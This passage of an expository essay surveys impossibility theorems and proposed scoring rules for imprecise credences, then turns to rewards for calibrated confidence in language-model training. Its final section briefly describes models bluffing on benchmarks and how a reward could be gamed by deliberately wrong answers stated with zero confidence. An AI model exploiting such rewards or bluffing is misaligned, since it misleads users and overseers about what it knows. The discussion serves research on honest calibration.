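She adds the principle that accuracy doesn't require anyone to adopt a belief state if, on every acceptable measure, some other state is at least as accurate whatever happens. So a concern for accuracy can never require a range for the mystery coin.

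Schoenfield's second proof covers ranges centred on 0.5 and doesn't assume that a single number can measure the accuracy of an imprecise state, which a defender of ranges might deny. Such a range treats heads and tails alike, so it should be equally accurate whichever way the coin lands, and so should a sharp 0.5. If the range were more accurate than 0.5 on heads, it would also be more accurate on tails. It would then dominate 0.5, which violates Probabilistic Admissibility.

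This second proof also works in reverse, so the sharp 0.5 is never more accurate than the range. Anybody who thinks that ranges are sometimes permissible and that only accuracy matters therefore cannot explain why a forecaster who knows a coin is fair should have a credence of 0.5 rather than a range from 0.05 to 0.95. People who think ranges are never permissible avoid this problem, because they have no reason to assume that nothing dominates a range.

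### Six principles that cannot all be true

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, generalise the theorem of Seidenfeld and colleagues and restate it as a conflict among six principles:

| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Imprecision | States of belief include ranges as well as single numbers. |
| Quantifiability | A number measures how inaccurate a state is. |
| Extensionality | Inaccuracy depends only on the state of belief and on whether the claim is true. |
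| Continuity | Similar states are similarly inaccurate. |
| Admissibility | If one state is at least as accurate as another whatever the truth, a forecaster who counts the second as rational also counts the first as rational. |
| Strict Immodesty | A rational forecaster counts her own state, and no other, as rational. |

"Rational" here means rational as far as accuracy goes. Strict Immodesty does for beliefs what strict propriety does for reports.

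A range can change gradually from 0.3–0.6 to 0.4–0.6, then to 0.4–0.7, then to 0.3–0.7, and finally back to 0.3–0.6. The penalty if the claim is true changes without jumps and ends where it began, so at least two different ranges along the way must have the same penalty. If one of those two has a smaller penalty when the claim is false, it is at least as accurate as the other whether the claim is true or false. If they tie, they are equally accurate either way. Admissibility then requires a forecaster who holds the range with the larger penalty, or either range if they tie, to count the other as rational too, which Strict Immodesty forbids.

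The argument does not apply to sharp credences, because a single number that changes continuously can return to its starting value only by passing back through values it has already taken. But the argument does not depend on sharp credences being allowed, so it would still hold if a designer banned sharp reports and required everyone to give a range.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler show that the principles still conflict if some penalties are allowed to be infinite, such as the penalty for the uninformative range from 0 to 1. Allowing a few jumps in the penalties does not remove the conflict either, because they would have to jump somewhere within every small neighbourhood of ranges.

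They report that Joyce would give up Quantifiability for imprecise states, so a range would have a set of penalties, one for each number in it. They object that the same reasoning applies to sharp believers. Someone might be right that it rains a lot in Seattle but wrong about which part of Germany Munich is in. Combining those two degrees of accuracy into one number depends on how much a person cares about each subject. If this indeterminacy is a reason to stop measuring accuracy with numbers, it applies to everybody, and Joyce would lose his own accuracy argument that credences should obey the rules of probability.

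Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler prefer to weaken Strict Immodesty. They hold that a rational forecaster must count her own state as rational but may count other states as rational too. For example, someone with a credence of 0.9 in rain need not think a credence of 0.901 is a mistake.

Measures of accuracy that meet this weaker requirement exist, but they ignore the width of a range. To exclude silly measures, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler add some modest conditions. A range that lies wholly closer to the truth than another must count as more accurate. Extending a range away from the truth must not make it more accurate, and extending it towards the truth must not make it less accurate. They prove (Theorem 4.1) that any measure meeting these conditions gives each range the same penalty as some single number inside it.

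The number with the same penalties as the range could be the midpoint, or a point a third of the way up. The proof uses two numbers in the range, one with the same penalty as the range if the claim is true and one with the same penalty if it is false. If the two numbers differed, either the range would dominate the numbers between them or those numbers would dominate the range.

The midpoint measure gives a completely ignorant forecaster the same penalty as one who is sure that a coin is fair. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler point out that an experimenter therefore can't use it to tell the two apart.

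### From ties to losses

Schoenfield's first proof and Theorem 4.1 both concern a single claim, but someone thinking about the mystery coin will also have opinions about its bias. She might distinguish four possibilities: the coin is fair and lands heads, it is fair and lands tails, it is biased and lands heads, or it is biased and lands tails. A range and a number that score the same in one of these cases may score differently in the others. For example, the range might do better in the second case and worse in the third.

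Berger and Das, in *Accuracy and Credal Imprecision*, close this gap by assuming that a belief state's overall accuracy depends only on its accuracy about each claim separately. They then prove that every imprecise state ties in accuracy with some assignment of single numbers, however many possibilities there are.

Those numbers can also break the rules of probability, which is worse for credal sets. Suppose a forecaster has a four-sided die and a five-sided die and knows nothing about the bias of either, so her range for each side is 0 to 1. On any measure that Berger and Das accept, that range scores the same as some single number, which is the same for all nine sides. For each die's numbers to add up to 1, that number would have to be 1/4 for the first die and 1/5 for the second. It can't be both, so at least one of her credal sets ties with numbers that break the rules of probability.

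Joyce had already argued that, on any reasonable measure of accuracy, some probability function dominates any numbers that break the rules of probability. If he is right, that function also dominates the credal set that ties with those numbers.

The loss can be large under the midpoint measure, which treats a range from 0 to 1 as 0.5. A forecaster who gives that range for each side of the four-sided die has a total Brier penalty of 4 × 0.25, or 1.00, while one who gives each side a probability of 1/4 has a penalty of 0.75, whichever side lands up. For the five-sided die, the penalties are 1.25 and 0.80. The midpoints add up to more than 1 for both dice, and the midpoint rule for betting failed for the same reason with the three candidates.

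The most doubtful step is the assumption that one can judge a state of belief claim by claim. Berger and Das themselves note that if the probabilities of heads and of tails in a credal set each range from 0.2 to 0.8, adding a function that gives both 0.8 leaves the ranges unchanged. On their assumption, the addition therefore makes no difference to accuracy, even though the function breaks the rules of probability. They suggest excluding such functions with a separate rule.

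A defender of credal sets could instead reject the assumption, because a measure based only on the ranges ignores information such as Boyd's lead over Ames in the local election. But rejecting it has limited benefit. Berger and Das prove, without using the assumption, that if any two states can be compared for accuracy, a state with the same range for each of n possibilities is exactly as accurate as one with a probability of 1/n for each. If the two can't be compared, accuracy still gives no reason to prefer the range.

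### Switching without new evidence

If a range and a number get the same accuracy score whatever happens, a person who cares only about accuracy has no reason not to swap one for the other whenever she likes. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield illustrate the problem in *Dilating and contracting arbitrarily* with Delia, whose evidence supports a credence of 0.1 that there is intelligent life on other planets. She would enjoy believing in it, so she widens her credence to the range from 0 to 1 and then narrows it to 0.9, without learning anything.

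One way of giving each range a set of penalties makes no range more or less accurate than any number inside it, so both steps are permissible. If each range has a single penalty instead, Delia's plan fails, because the range from 0 to 1 ties with only one number. But she could still switch between that number and the range as often as she liked.

Builes and colleagues find this unacceptable and try to do better without penalties, by judging credences on the guesses they permit. Suppose someone with a credence of 0.4 in rain tomorrow must guess either that it will rain or that a fair coin will land heads. She has to guess heads, because she thinks it more likely. If she widened her credence in rain to a range from 0.3 to 0.7, she could make either guess. Widening would therefore only let her make a guess she now considers less likely to be right, so she has a reason not to widen.

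The same reasoning does not stop someone with the range from 0.3 to 0.7 from narrowing it to 0.4. She regards neither guess as better, so she loses nothing by moving to a credence that permits only one of them. Builes and colleagues compare her to an easygoing person planning an evening with a picky friend. She can happily let the friend choose, but the friend has good reason not to let her choose.

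Builes and colleagues also consider letting people decline to guess, which might give ranges a distinct role. But even someone with sharp credences might well decline to choose between snow in New York in July and snow there in September, because both are so unlikely. Her guesses would then no longer reveal which she considers more likely. Builes and colleagues conclude that accuracy gives people a reason to keep a sharp credence but none to keep an imprecise one.

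### Does imprecision still have a claim on us?

Some philosophers take these results as a reason to reject imprecise credences altogether. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler report that Richard Pettigrew and Hannes Leitgeb favoured this response in conversation. On this view, a credence is an attempt to get close to the truth, and people follow evidence because it brings them closer. If a range is never more accurate than a suitable number, and is sometimes less accurate whatever happens, it is hard to see what a person gains by using a range to match vague evidence.

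This is a serious problem for Joyce, who defends both credal sets and the view that accuracy is the basis of all rules about belief. Schoenfield quotes him as writing that rules of evidence "have no independent normative status". He cannot simply answer that imprecise credences follow the evidence, because on his view following the evidence matters only if it makes people more accurate.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler argue that the usual grounds for imprecise credences have always been about evidence, not accuracy. They imagine a historian, Alison, who knows that President Chester Arthur wore mutton-chop whiskers, and Bill, who believes it only because he thinks every nineteenth-century president did. Their beliefs about Arthur are equally accurate, but Alison's has much better evidence behind it. If evidential support matters in its own right, it can give a forecaster a reason to choose a range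 over an equally accurate number.

Berger and Das reply that their dice example undermines this compromise. In at least one of the two cases, the range that the evidence seems to call for scores worse than the best sharp credence. The evidence would then have to outweigh accuracy rather than just break a tie, which is a much stronger claim that the example of Alison and Bill does not support.

One could resist their result by questioning Joyce's argument that credences which break the rules of probability always score worse than some credences which obey them. In *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, Norton argues that this reasoning is circular because it relies on scoring rules designed to favour probabilities. Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.3 in rain and 0.3 in no rain. Under the Brier score, she does best by reporting 0.5 for each, so the rule rewards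 her for misreporting her beliefs.

The argument also depends on the exact form of the rule. If the square in the Brier score is changed to a power of 2.01 or 1.99, the rule no longer favours probabilities when there are more than two outcomes. With 28 outcomes and a power of 4, someone who treats them all alike does best by giving each a credence of 1/4, for a total of 7. Norton reviews several attempts to justify strictly proper rules on independent grounds and finds that each appeals mainly to people who already accept probabilities.

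Norton is attacking the requirement that credences add up, not the assumption that they are single numbers, though he notes that this assumption also needs a justification. His objection is therefore of limited help to defenders of credal sets. It weakens Berger and Das's result about the dice, but most of those defenders would not want to use it, because the functions in their sets obey the rules of probability.

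A defender of ranges can object that scoring rules that are strictly proper for sharp forecasters exclude ranges from the start. This objection has some force against Seidenfeld and colleagues, who begin with such rules. But Schoenfield's proof does not assume strict propriety, and the loop of ranges does not involve sharp credences at all. The loop argument relies on the fact that a range has two ends that can move independently, and no continuous penalty can track both.

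### What a scoring rule cannot elicit

Even if all the theorems are right, they show only that no rule gives people an incentive to report an honest range. To conclude that such a range is irrational, one must also assume that only accuracy can justify a state of belief. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler make a similar point about strict propriety. An experimenter needs a strictly proper rule to find out what people believe, but this gives those people no reason to think that theirs is the only rational belief.

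Even if a scoring rule elicited honest ranges, that would not show that ranges are rational, since the Brier score rewards honest reports of sharp credences whether they are sensible or foolish.

A single score also doesn't show the weight of a sharp forecaster's evidence, since a report of 50% gets the same score for the fair coin and the mystery coin. The equal scores don't mean that her evidence is the same for both coins. She can show the difference by answering a second question, such as how likely the second toss is to land heads if the first one does. Her answer shows how resilient her 50% is, and the Brier score rewards her for giving it honestly.

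A second question is much less useful for a forecaster with a credal set. Her answer will usually be another range, and an ordinary scoring rule gives her no more reason to be honest about that range than about the first. Sharp probabilities therefore have a practical advantage, even if Joyce is right that thin evidence calls for a set.

The theorems assume that the penalty is a single number that varies continuously and depends only on the report and the outcome. Anyone who wants to use scoring to get honest ranges from a forecaster, or from a language model in training, has to relax one of those conditions, for example by comparing reports on one penalty and using a second to break ties, or by choosing the penalty at random. The alternative is to judge whether the forecaster's evidence supports the range she gave.

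## Proposed ways to score imprecise forecasts

Suppose a forecaster's probability range for rain tomorrow is 0.2 to 0.6, and a weather service wants to pay her in a way that rewards reporting both ends honestly. Because of the impossibility theorems, researchers have tried changing the penalty itself, what it depends on, or their assumptions about how she chooses.

### Scoring each end separately

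Seidenfeld and colleagues, who proved one of the theorems, also found a way around it. They score the two ends of the range with different versions of the Brier score and never add the results:

| | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Lower score, for a reported lower end x | (1 − x)² | 1 + x² |
| Upper score, for a reported upper end y | 1 + (1 − y)² | y² |

Each score adds a penalty of 1 to one of the outcomes, whatever the forecaster reports. This penalty doesn't change which report is best for someone with a sharp probability, so both scores are strictly proper. But for someone who follows Gamma-maximin, it determines which probability function in her credal set is the worst case.

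If a function gives rain a probability of P, the expected lower score is

P(1 − x)² + (1 − P)(1 + x²) = 1 + x² − 2xP.

This is largest when P is smallest, so her worst case is always P = 0.2. The expected penalty there is (x − 0.2)² + 0.96, which she minimises by reporting 0.2. The expected upper score is

P(1 + (1 − y)²) + (1 − P)y² = y² + 2P(1 − y),

which is largest when P is largest. Her worst case is now P = 0.6, where the expected penalty is (y − 0.6)² + 0.84, so she reports 0.6.

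Without the extra penalties, the worst case would depend on what she reported. *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2025) shows that a Gamma-maximin forecaster facing the ordinary Brier score reports 0.5 if her range includes it, and otherwise the end nearest to 0.5. With a range of 0.2 to 0.6, she reports 0.5. The paper also gives another strictly proper rule under which she would report about 0.577, and nobody could recover her range from either number.

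Adding the two scores together would again reward her for hiding her range. If it rains, the honest report of 0.2 to 0.6 has a total penalty of 1.80, while reporting 0.4 for both ends has a total of 1.72. If it stays dry, the totals are 1.40 and 1.32. In general, the total penalty for a range is higher than the penalty for reporting its midpoint at both ends, by half the square of the range's width.

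Seidenfeld and colleagues instead compare reports on the lower score first and use the upper score only to break ties. The forecaster therefore picks 0.2 as her lower end, then picks 0.6 as her upper end from the reports that share that lower end. Comparing the upper scores first would give the same result. This two-tier score is strictly proper for forecasters who follow Gamma-maximin, whether or not they first discard every option that isn't E-admissible.

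The drawback is that the penalty is now a pair of numbers, and the weather service can't pay the forecaster in a way that matches the dictionary ranking. Under that ranking, even the smallest improvement in the lower score outweighs any improvement in the upper score. A payment has to trade one score against the other at some rate, which turns the pair back into a single number.

After she reports, the service could toss a coin to decide which of the two scores to use. If she works out her worst case separately for heads and for tails, she will report 0.2 and 0.6. But if she averages the two penalties before finding her worst case, she is minimising half their sum and will report 0.5 for both ends.

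The two-tier score also works only if the designer knows how the forecaster makes decisions, because the width of the reported range depends on the forecaster's caution as well as her evidence. Suppose the forecaster follows the Hurwicz rule and gives her worst and best cases equal weight. She will then report 0.4 for both ends and appear to have a sharp credence. If she gives the worst case a weight of 0.75, she will report 0.3 to 0.5.

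Schervish and colleagues suggest using an ordinary strictly proper rule to identify a forecaster's credal set. A forecaster who follows E-admissibility is willing to submit any probability in her set, and no other. The method can therefore identify gaps in the set. For example, she might rely on two experts who disagree, and be willing to submit 0.2 or 0.6 but nothing in between. (If she followed maximality, she would also accept the numbers in between.) But the rule scores only the number she submits, so it gives her no incentive to be honest about which others she would have accepted.

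### Konek's two kinds of error

Konek (2023), in *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts*, abandons the search for one scoring rule that suits every forecaster. Konek represents a forecaster's beliefs by the bets she finds acceptable. She makes a false judgment if she accepts a bet that loses, and misses a true one if she fails to accept a bet that would have won. Konek's rules combine both kinds of error into a single penalty that grows with the size of the losses and missed gains.

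A simple version for one claim uses tickets that pay $1 if it rains, at every price from $0 to $1. A forecaster with a range from p to q will buy a ticket at any price up to p and sell one at any price from q upwards. At prices in between she does neither. If it rains, she loses money on the tickets she sold and misses a profit on those she didn't buy. Let F be the weight on false judgments and M the weight on missed ones. Adding up the errors over all prices, and doubling the total to remove a fraction, gives

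M(1 − p)² + F(1 − q)² if it rains, and

F p² + M q² if it does not.

If F and M are equal, this is the sum of two Brier scores again, and every range scores worse than its midpoint. More generally, Konek proves that if both kinds of error count equally and in proportion to the money involved, anyone with a sharp probability function expects it to score better than any other state of belief.

Ranges can do better if false judgments count for more than missed ones. Someone who knows that a coin is fair then has the following best reports:

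| Weight on false judgments, relative to missed ones | Best report for a coin known to be fair |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| 9 | 0.1 to 0.9 |

The forecaster knows the chance of heads exactly, so thin evidence doesn't explain these ranges. With a weight of 2, the range from 1/3 to 2/3 has a penalty of about 0.67 whether the coin lands heads or tails, compared with 0.75 for a report of 0.5. A Gamma-maximin forecaster who knows almost nothing about the mystery coin would also report 1/3 to 2/3. The designer decides how much caution to reward by choosing the weights, and the score rewards the same amount of caution for both coins.

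Konek's own method is more flexible than this example. It starts from a credal set and constructs penalties under which nothing dominates that set. Konek also wants every other undominated state to be coherent, meaning that its bets fit together as the theory of credal sets requires. Konek says the paper only makes progress towards a general proof. If the method succeeds, defenders of ranges could answer the claim that accuracy never favours them, because each reasonable range would be undominated on some measure of accuracy.

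That answer doesn't help much in getting honest forecasts. To choose a rule that favours the range the evidence supports, the weather service must already know that range, which is what it wanted to learn from the forecaster. The rules seem more useful to someone with an independent reason to fear one kind of error. A hospital might decide that acting on a false claim does four times as much harm as missing a true one, and set the weights accordingly. It would then get reports that suit its priorities, but it shouldn't treat their width as a measure of how much the forecaster knows.

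### Intervals for quantities

A well-established score already exists for a different kind of range. During the COVID-19 pandemic, as Konek recounts, modelling teams sent the COVID-19 Forecast Hub intervals for future numbers of cases, hospitalisations and deaths. If a team gives 100 to 200 as its 80% interval for next week's hospital admissions, it assigns an 80% probability to the number falling inside the interval, 10% to it falling below and 10% to it falling above. The range covers numbers of patients, and the probabilities attached to it are sharp.

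The interval score for such a forecast is

(width of the interval) + (2/α) × (distance by which the true value falls outside it),

where α is the probability that the interval leaves out. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2 and 2/α is 10. If there are 150 admissions, the team's penalty is just the width, 100. If there are 215, its penalty is 100 + 10 × 15, or 250.

Raising the upper end by one admission always adds 1 to the penalty, and subtracts 10 if the true number lies above the interval. The team therefore minimizes its expected penalty by raising the upper end until it thinks there is exactly a 10% chance that the true number is higher. The same reasoning sets the lower end. The impossibility theorems don't rule out this score, because it elicits two percentiles of a single sharp distribution.

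The Hub averaged interval scores over several values of α. By November 2021, it was combining the ten models with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks and giving more weight to those with stronger records. Konek, like the Hub's assessors, treats the teams' intervals as imprecise forecasts, but a team with sharp probabilities would also submit intervals.

The interval score does not work for a probability range. Suppose the weather service counts rain as 1 and no rain as 0, and asks for an 80% interval. A forecaster whose probability of rain is between 10% and 90% then does best by reporting 0 to 1, even if they are certain that the chance is exactly 50%. Below 10%, the best report is 0 for both ends, and above 90% it is 1 for both. An AI system could therefore have an excellent record on intervals for admissions or prices while its probability ranges for single events meant very little.

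### Measuring accuracy against chances

A chance is also a quantity, so someone who could find out the chance of an event could score a range against it. In *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* (2015), Carr proposed measuring a credence's accuracy by how well it fits the chance that a claim is true, instead of whether the claim is true. This proposal supports the view that a person's credal set should cover every chance her evidence leaves open, although Carr later defended sharp credences.

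The interval score can illustrate the idea, although it was not designed for this purpose. Suppose that after a forecaster reports on the mystery coin, somebody tosses it so many times that its chance of heads becomes clear. Under the 80% version of the score, a report of 0.05 to 0.95 gets a penalty of 0.9 whatever the chance turns out to be. A report of 0.5 gets a penalty of 4.5 if the chance turns out to be 0.05 or 0.95. A Gamma-maximin forecaster who hasn't ruled out any chance in that range should report the full range. For the fair coin she should report 0.5, which gets a penalty of zero. The best report here depends on the evidence, unlike in the example with Konek's weights.

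This works because a coin's chance of heads could have many values, but the coin can land in only two ways. No single number is close to all the values the forecaster considers possible, so reporting a range has an advantage.

One objection to chance-based measures is that people want beliefs close to the truth, and the chance may be far from it. If a fair coin lands heads, someone who was 90% confident of heads was closer to the truth than someone who was 50% confident, but a chance-based measure ranks the second person higher. A defender can reply that the first person was merely lucky.

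A more serious limitation is that chances are often unknown or trivial. No one can rerun a ceasefire a thousand times to find out how likely it was to hold. For a claim about a settled fact, such as which of two lakes is deeper, the chance is 0 or 1. Measuring accuracy against the chance is then the same as measuring it against the truth, so the impossibility theorems apply again. The proposal is better suited to tests in which a researcher sets the chances, for example by programming simulated coins, and tells the forecaster only part of what she knows.

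### Scoring the decisions that a range supports

In 2024, Christian Fröhlich and Robert Williamson proposed that a score for an imprecise forecast should depend on a data model and a decision problem. The data model is a set of probability distributions that the data might come from. The decision problem specifies what the user of the forecast can do and what she stands to lose. According to *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, the user in their proposal prepares for the worst distribution in the set. Fröhlich and Williamson found that honest reports never score worse than dishonest ones, but some dishonest reports may score just as well.

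They also find that a forecast can score well without being well calibrated, and a small example shows how this might happen. Suppose 20% of patients return within a month at one hospital and 60% at another. A planner will receive records from one of the two, or from a mixture of them, and must enter a single probability that a patient will return. Her forecast is scored by the Brier penalty. Entering 0.5 minimizes her worst-case expected penalty, for the same reason that the Gamma-maximin forecaster reported 0.5 for rain.

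Forecasts of "0.2 to 0.6", "0 to 1" and a sharp "0.5" would all lead her to enter 0.5, so all three score 0.25. Only the first correctly describes the two hospitals, and the sharp forecast is miscalibrated at both. With sharp forecasts and a single known source of data, a miscalibrated forecast can't match the expected score of a correct one, because under a strictly proper rule the true frequency alone has the best expected score.

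The wrong range does the planner no harm as long as this is her only decision. If another user had to set aside beds for returning patients and could enter a different number, "0 to 1" might lead her to reserve far too many. A score tied to one decision therefore gives little assurance to people who will use the forecast for something else. People also have to agree on the data model before scoring can start.

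### Paying by a random draw

In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2025), Anurag Singh, Siu Lun Chau and Krikamol Muandet also involve the person who will use the forecast. They begin by calling a scoring rule proper if an honest report does at least as well as any other report under every probability function in the forecaster's credal set. By their own impossibility theorem (Theorem 4.2), no rule is strictly proper in this sense, and a rule can be proper only if it gives every report the same score.

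To see why, take a forecaster who knows nothing about tomorrow's weather. Her credal set includes certainty that it will rain and certainty that it will not. Her honest report of "0 to 1" must therefore do at least as well as any rival if it rains, and also if it stays dry. Now take a forecaster with a sharp credence of 0.3. She must expect to do at least as well by reporting 0.3 as by reporting "0 to 1". But "0 to 1" is never worse, so the two reports must tie in both outcomes. The same argument applies to any range. (It leaves one exception, since a rule could still give a worse score to somebody who was certain and wrong.)

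This theorem doesn't require penalties to vary continuously, but its definition is demanding because a forecaster with a credal set is often undecided between two reports.

Singh and colleagues try to resolve the forecaster's indecision by having the decision maker announce how she will turn a range into a decision. She pays the forecaster a fixed fee plus a share of the results. If she announces that she will always use the midpoint, no report earns more than an honest 0.2 to 0.6, but "0.4" and "0.3 to 0.5" earn just as much because they have the same midpoint. Singh and colleagues prove that ties of this kind occur under any fixed method that respects preferences shared by every probability function in the forecaster's set, including methods based on the Hurwicz rule, which Konek had used in earlier work.

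The proposed solution keeps the forecaster from knowing which method will apply. The decision maker announces that, after receiving the range, she will draw a random weight between 0 and 1, with every weight possible. A weight of 0 gives the lower end of the range, 1 gives the upper end, and 0.5 gives the midpoint. She then makes the best decision for the resulting probability and pays the forecaster accordingly.

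Suppose that the payment is a fee minus the Brier penalty on that probability. For the forecaster whose range is 0.2 to 0.6, the expected penalties are as follows:

| Weight drawn | Probability she uses to judge the payment | Expected penalty, reporting 0.2 to 0.6 | Expected penalty, reporting 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.240 | 0.280 |
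| Average, if all weights are equally likely | | 0.227 | 0.240 |

The honest range does better on average and never does worse. If a forecaster's reported lower end is off by a and her upper end by b, she expects an extra penalty of (a² + ab + b²)/3. This is zero only if a and b are both zero, so the scheme is strictly proper.

Singh and colleagues checked this with a simulated forecaster whose range was 0.4 to 0.6. Under the random draw, only the honest report had the highest expected score. When the decision maker always used the midpoint, reporting a sharp 0.5 did equally well. (The paper's formula for the decision maker's payoff lacks a minus sign, without which she would be rewarding errors.)

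The second column of the table contains the crucial assumption. The forecaster weighs her own credal set by the same draw that the decision maker uses. If the draw is 0, she judges her expected payment as if the probability of rain were 0.2, and if it is 1, as if the probability were 0.6. But the draw has nothing to do with the weather. If she simply averages the penalties over all the draws, without letting the draw affect how she thinks about rain, her choice looks different:

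| Report | Average penalty if it rains | Average penalty if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.373 | 0.173 |
| 0.4 | 0.360 | 0.160 |

Reporting 0.4 is now better whether or not it rains, so it is better under every probability function in her credal set. The penalty averaged over the draws is an ordinary scoring rule, so the older impossibility theorems apply to it. The same was true when the weather service tossed a coin to choose between the lower and upper scores.

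The best defence of the assumption is that the forecaster works for the decision maker. Her credal set doesn't tell her how to weigh its members, so she may reasonably adopt the decision maker's weights. This explains why she is allowed to judge each draw in this way, but not why she should when she could report 0.4 and get a smaller average penalty whatever the weather. The theorem therefore shows how to get honest ranges from forecasters who follow the announced procedure, but not necessarily from people or programs that only try to reduce their average penalty.

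The scheme also needs a decision that is sensitive to small changes in probability. If the decision maker chooses only whether to carry an umbrella, many different ranges will lead to the same choices and payments. And for the forecaster to receive a true share of the results, the decision maker has to act on the weight she drew. A very cautious person might then have to act on the most optimistic end of the range.

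### Betting against a partly known urn

Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill (2026), in *Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs*, replace the scoring rule with choices between bets. An older method measures a person's probability for an event by offering a choice between betting on the event and betting on drawing a red ball from an urn with known proportions of red and blue balls. The experimenter varies the proportion of red balls until the person is equally happy with either bet. If the person has a sharp credence, that proportion is their probability for the event.

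If she has a range and follows the Hurwicz rule, the proportion also depends on her attitude to ambiguity. In an example from the paper, a person is as happy to bet on drawing a yellow chip from a bag as on drawing a red ball from an urn with 66% red balls. She is as happy to bet against yellow as on red when the urn has 26% red balls. These two answers don't determine her range for yellow, because the weight she gives her worst case is also unknown. The range might be 0.5 to 0.9 if that weight is 0.6, or 0.65 to 0.75 if it is 0.9.

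Abdellaoui and colleagues solve this by using urns whose contents are only partly known. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, of which at least 50 are red and at least 10 are blue, and the colors of the other 40 are unknown. The probability of drawing red then ranges from 0.5 to 0.9. A person with the same range for yellow will be indifferent between betting on yellow and on red, and between betting against yellow and on blue, whatever her attitude to ambiguity. No other urn will satisfy both conditions unless she gives her worst and best cases equal weight. In that case her choices depend only on the midpoint of a range, so they can't reveal the range's width.

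In the experiments, a computer helped each participant find her matching urn through a series of choices, which she could then correct. At the end it picked one choice at random, and she played the bet she had chosen for €20. She could not do better on any of the listed choices by misstating her preference. (The list itself depended on her earlier answers, so this guarantee doesn't cover attempts to steer which choices would appear.)

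The method avoids the impossibility theorems because the payment depends on both the event and a draw from an urn whose exact chances the forecaster hasn't been told. It assumes that she feels the same way about unknown chances in the urn as she does about unknown chances of the event. If she suspects experimenters of rigging urns but has no such worry about the weather, the method would measure her range incorrectly.

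In one experiment, 101 students considered bags of green and yellow chips after seeing the results of 4, 20 or 100 earlier draws. For some bags they made choices between bets, and for others they simply stated a range on a slider. The median widths were:

| Earlier draws | Half green, from choices | Half green, stated | A quarter green, from choices | A quarter green, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
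| 4 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

The ranges inferred from students' choices narrowed as the evidence grew. When half the draws were green, 49 of 51 students had a wider range after 4 draws than after 100. The ranges were still cautious by the standards of Walley's imprecise beta model, where a larger value of the parameter s gives wider ranges. Matching a width of 0.64 after 4 draws requires an s of about 7, and matching a width of 0.10 after 100 draws requires about 11. In 80% of cases, the range contained the probability that a Bayesian would reach from a uniform prior.

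The students' ranges for less artificial events followed a similar pattern. In another experiment, 52 business students gave ranges with a median width of 0.09 for marks in a mathematics exam they had sat, and 0.14 for a text-summary exam whose marking they considered less predictable. Paris students gave slightly wider ranges for temperatures in Sydney (0.28) than in Paris (0.23), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

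Abdellaoui and colleagues conclude that stated ranges are broadly similar to those revealed by choices, which supports their use in large surveys, but the study's data give reason for more caution. The median stated width was exactly 0.50 in five of the six conditions, so many students may have chosen a convenient range without much regard to the evidence. After 100 draws, half of them green, the stated ranges were five times as wide as those from choices. Using stated ranges might do little harm in a survey meant only to find a typical range, but it would cause errors in one that used width to tell well-supported probabilities from poorly supported ones.

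The students in these experiments had an incentive because they wanted to win the €20. A language model can answer the same questions about urns, but unless its training has given it a stake in the bets, its choices are only another way of stating a range.

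## What training AI models to give one calibrated number does

Developers can train a language model with rewards that depend on its forecasts. Pretraining, the first stage of training, already uses a strictly proper scoring rule. For each token in a huge body of text, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token.

A pretrained model assigns probabilities to tokens, not to claims, and thin evidence causes errors even at this stage. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

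Developers then refine the model in a second stage called post-training, often by reinforcement learning. The model generates several answers to a question, a program checks each one, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that this reward "is indifferent to the model's confidence", so a confident mistake gets the same 0 as a hesitant one.

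Most of the tests that developers use to compare models reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. A model that guesses a birthday at random has about a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, while one that answers "I don't know" scores nothing. Kalai and colleagues imagine a Model A that never states a falsehood and admits when it is unsure, and a Model B that is the same except that it guesses whenever it is unsure. Model B gets the higher score. When they asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

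Their remedy is to change the scoring of the main tests so that models no longer lose points for admitting uncertainty. For example, a test could give 1 point for a right answer, subtract 3 for a wrong one, and give 0 for "I don't know", so that answering would raise the expected score only if the answer was more than 75% likely to be right. That would discourage bluffing, but a model should still give the same response, "I don't know", when asked to call the toss of a fair coin and when asked a yes-or-no question about which it has no information.

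### Rewarding a stated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to state a probability along with its answer. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes out its reasoning and gives an answer.
2. It writes an analysis of how reliable the answer is and states a confidence q between 0 and 1.
3. A program compares the answer with the correct one and sets a to 1 if they match and 0 if they do not.
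4. The response earns a reward of a − (q − a)², and training makes it more likely if it earned more than the model's other responses to the same question.

The second term of the reward is the Brier penalty.

| Stated confidence | Reward if the answer is right | Reward if the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 10% | 0.19 | −0.01 |

If an answer has a probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p), or p². This rises with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. With the Brier penalty alone, it could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating a confidence of zero. With a logarithmic penalty, the model could still gain by doing this, even with the reward for correctness. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward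 of about −0.19, compared with 0 for a deliberately wrong answer stated with zero confidence.

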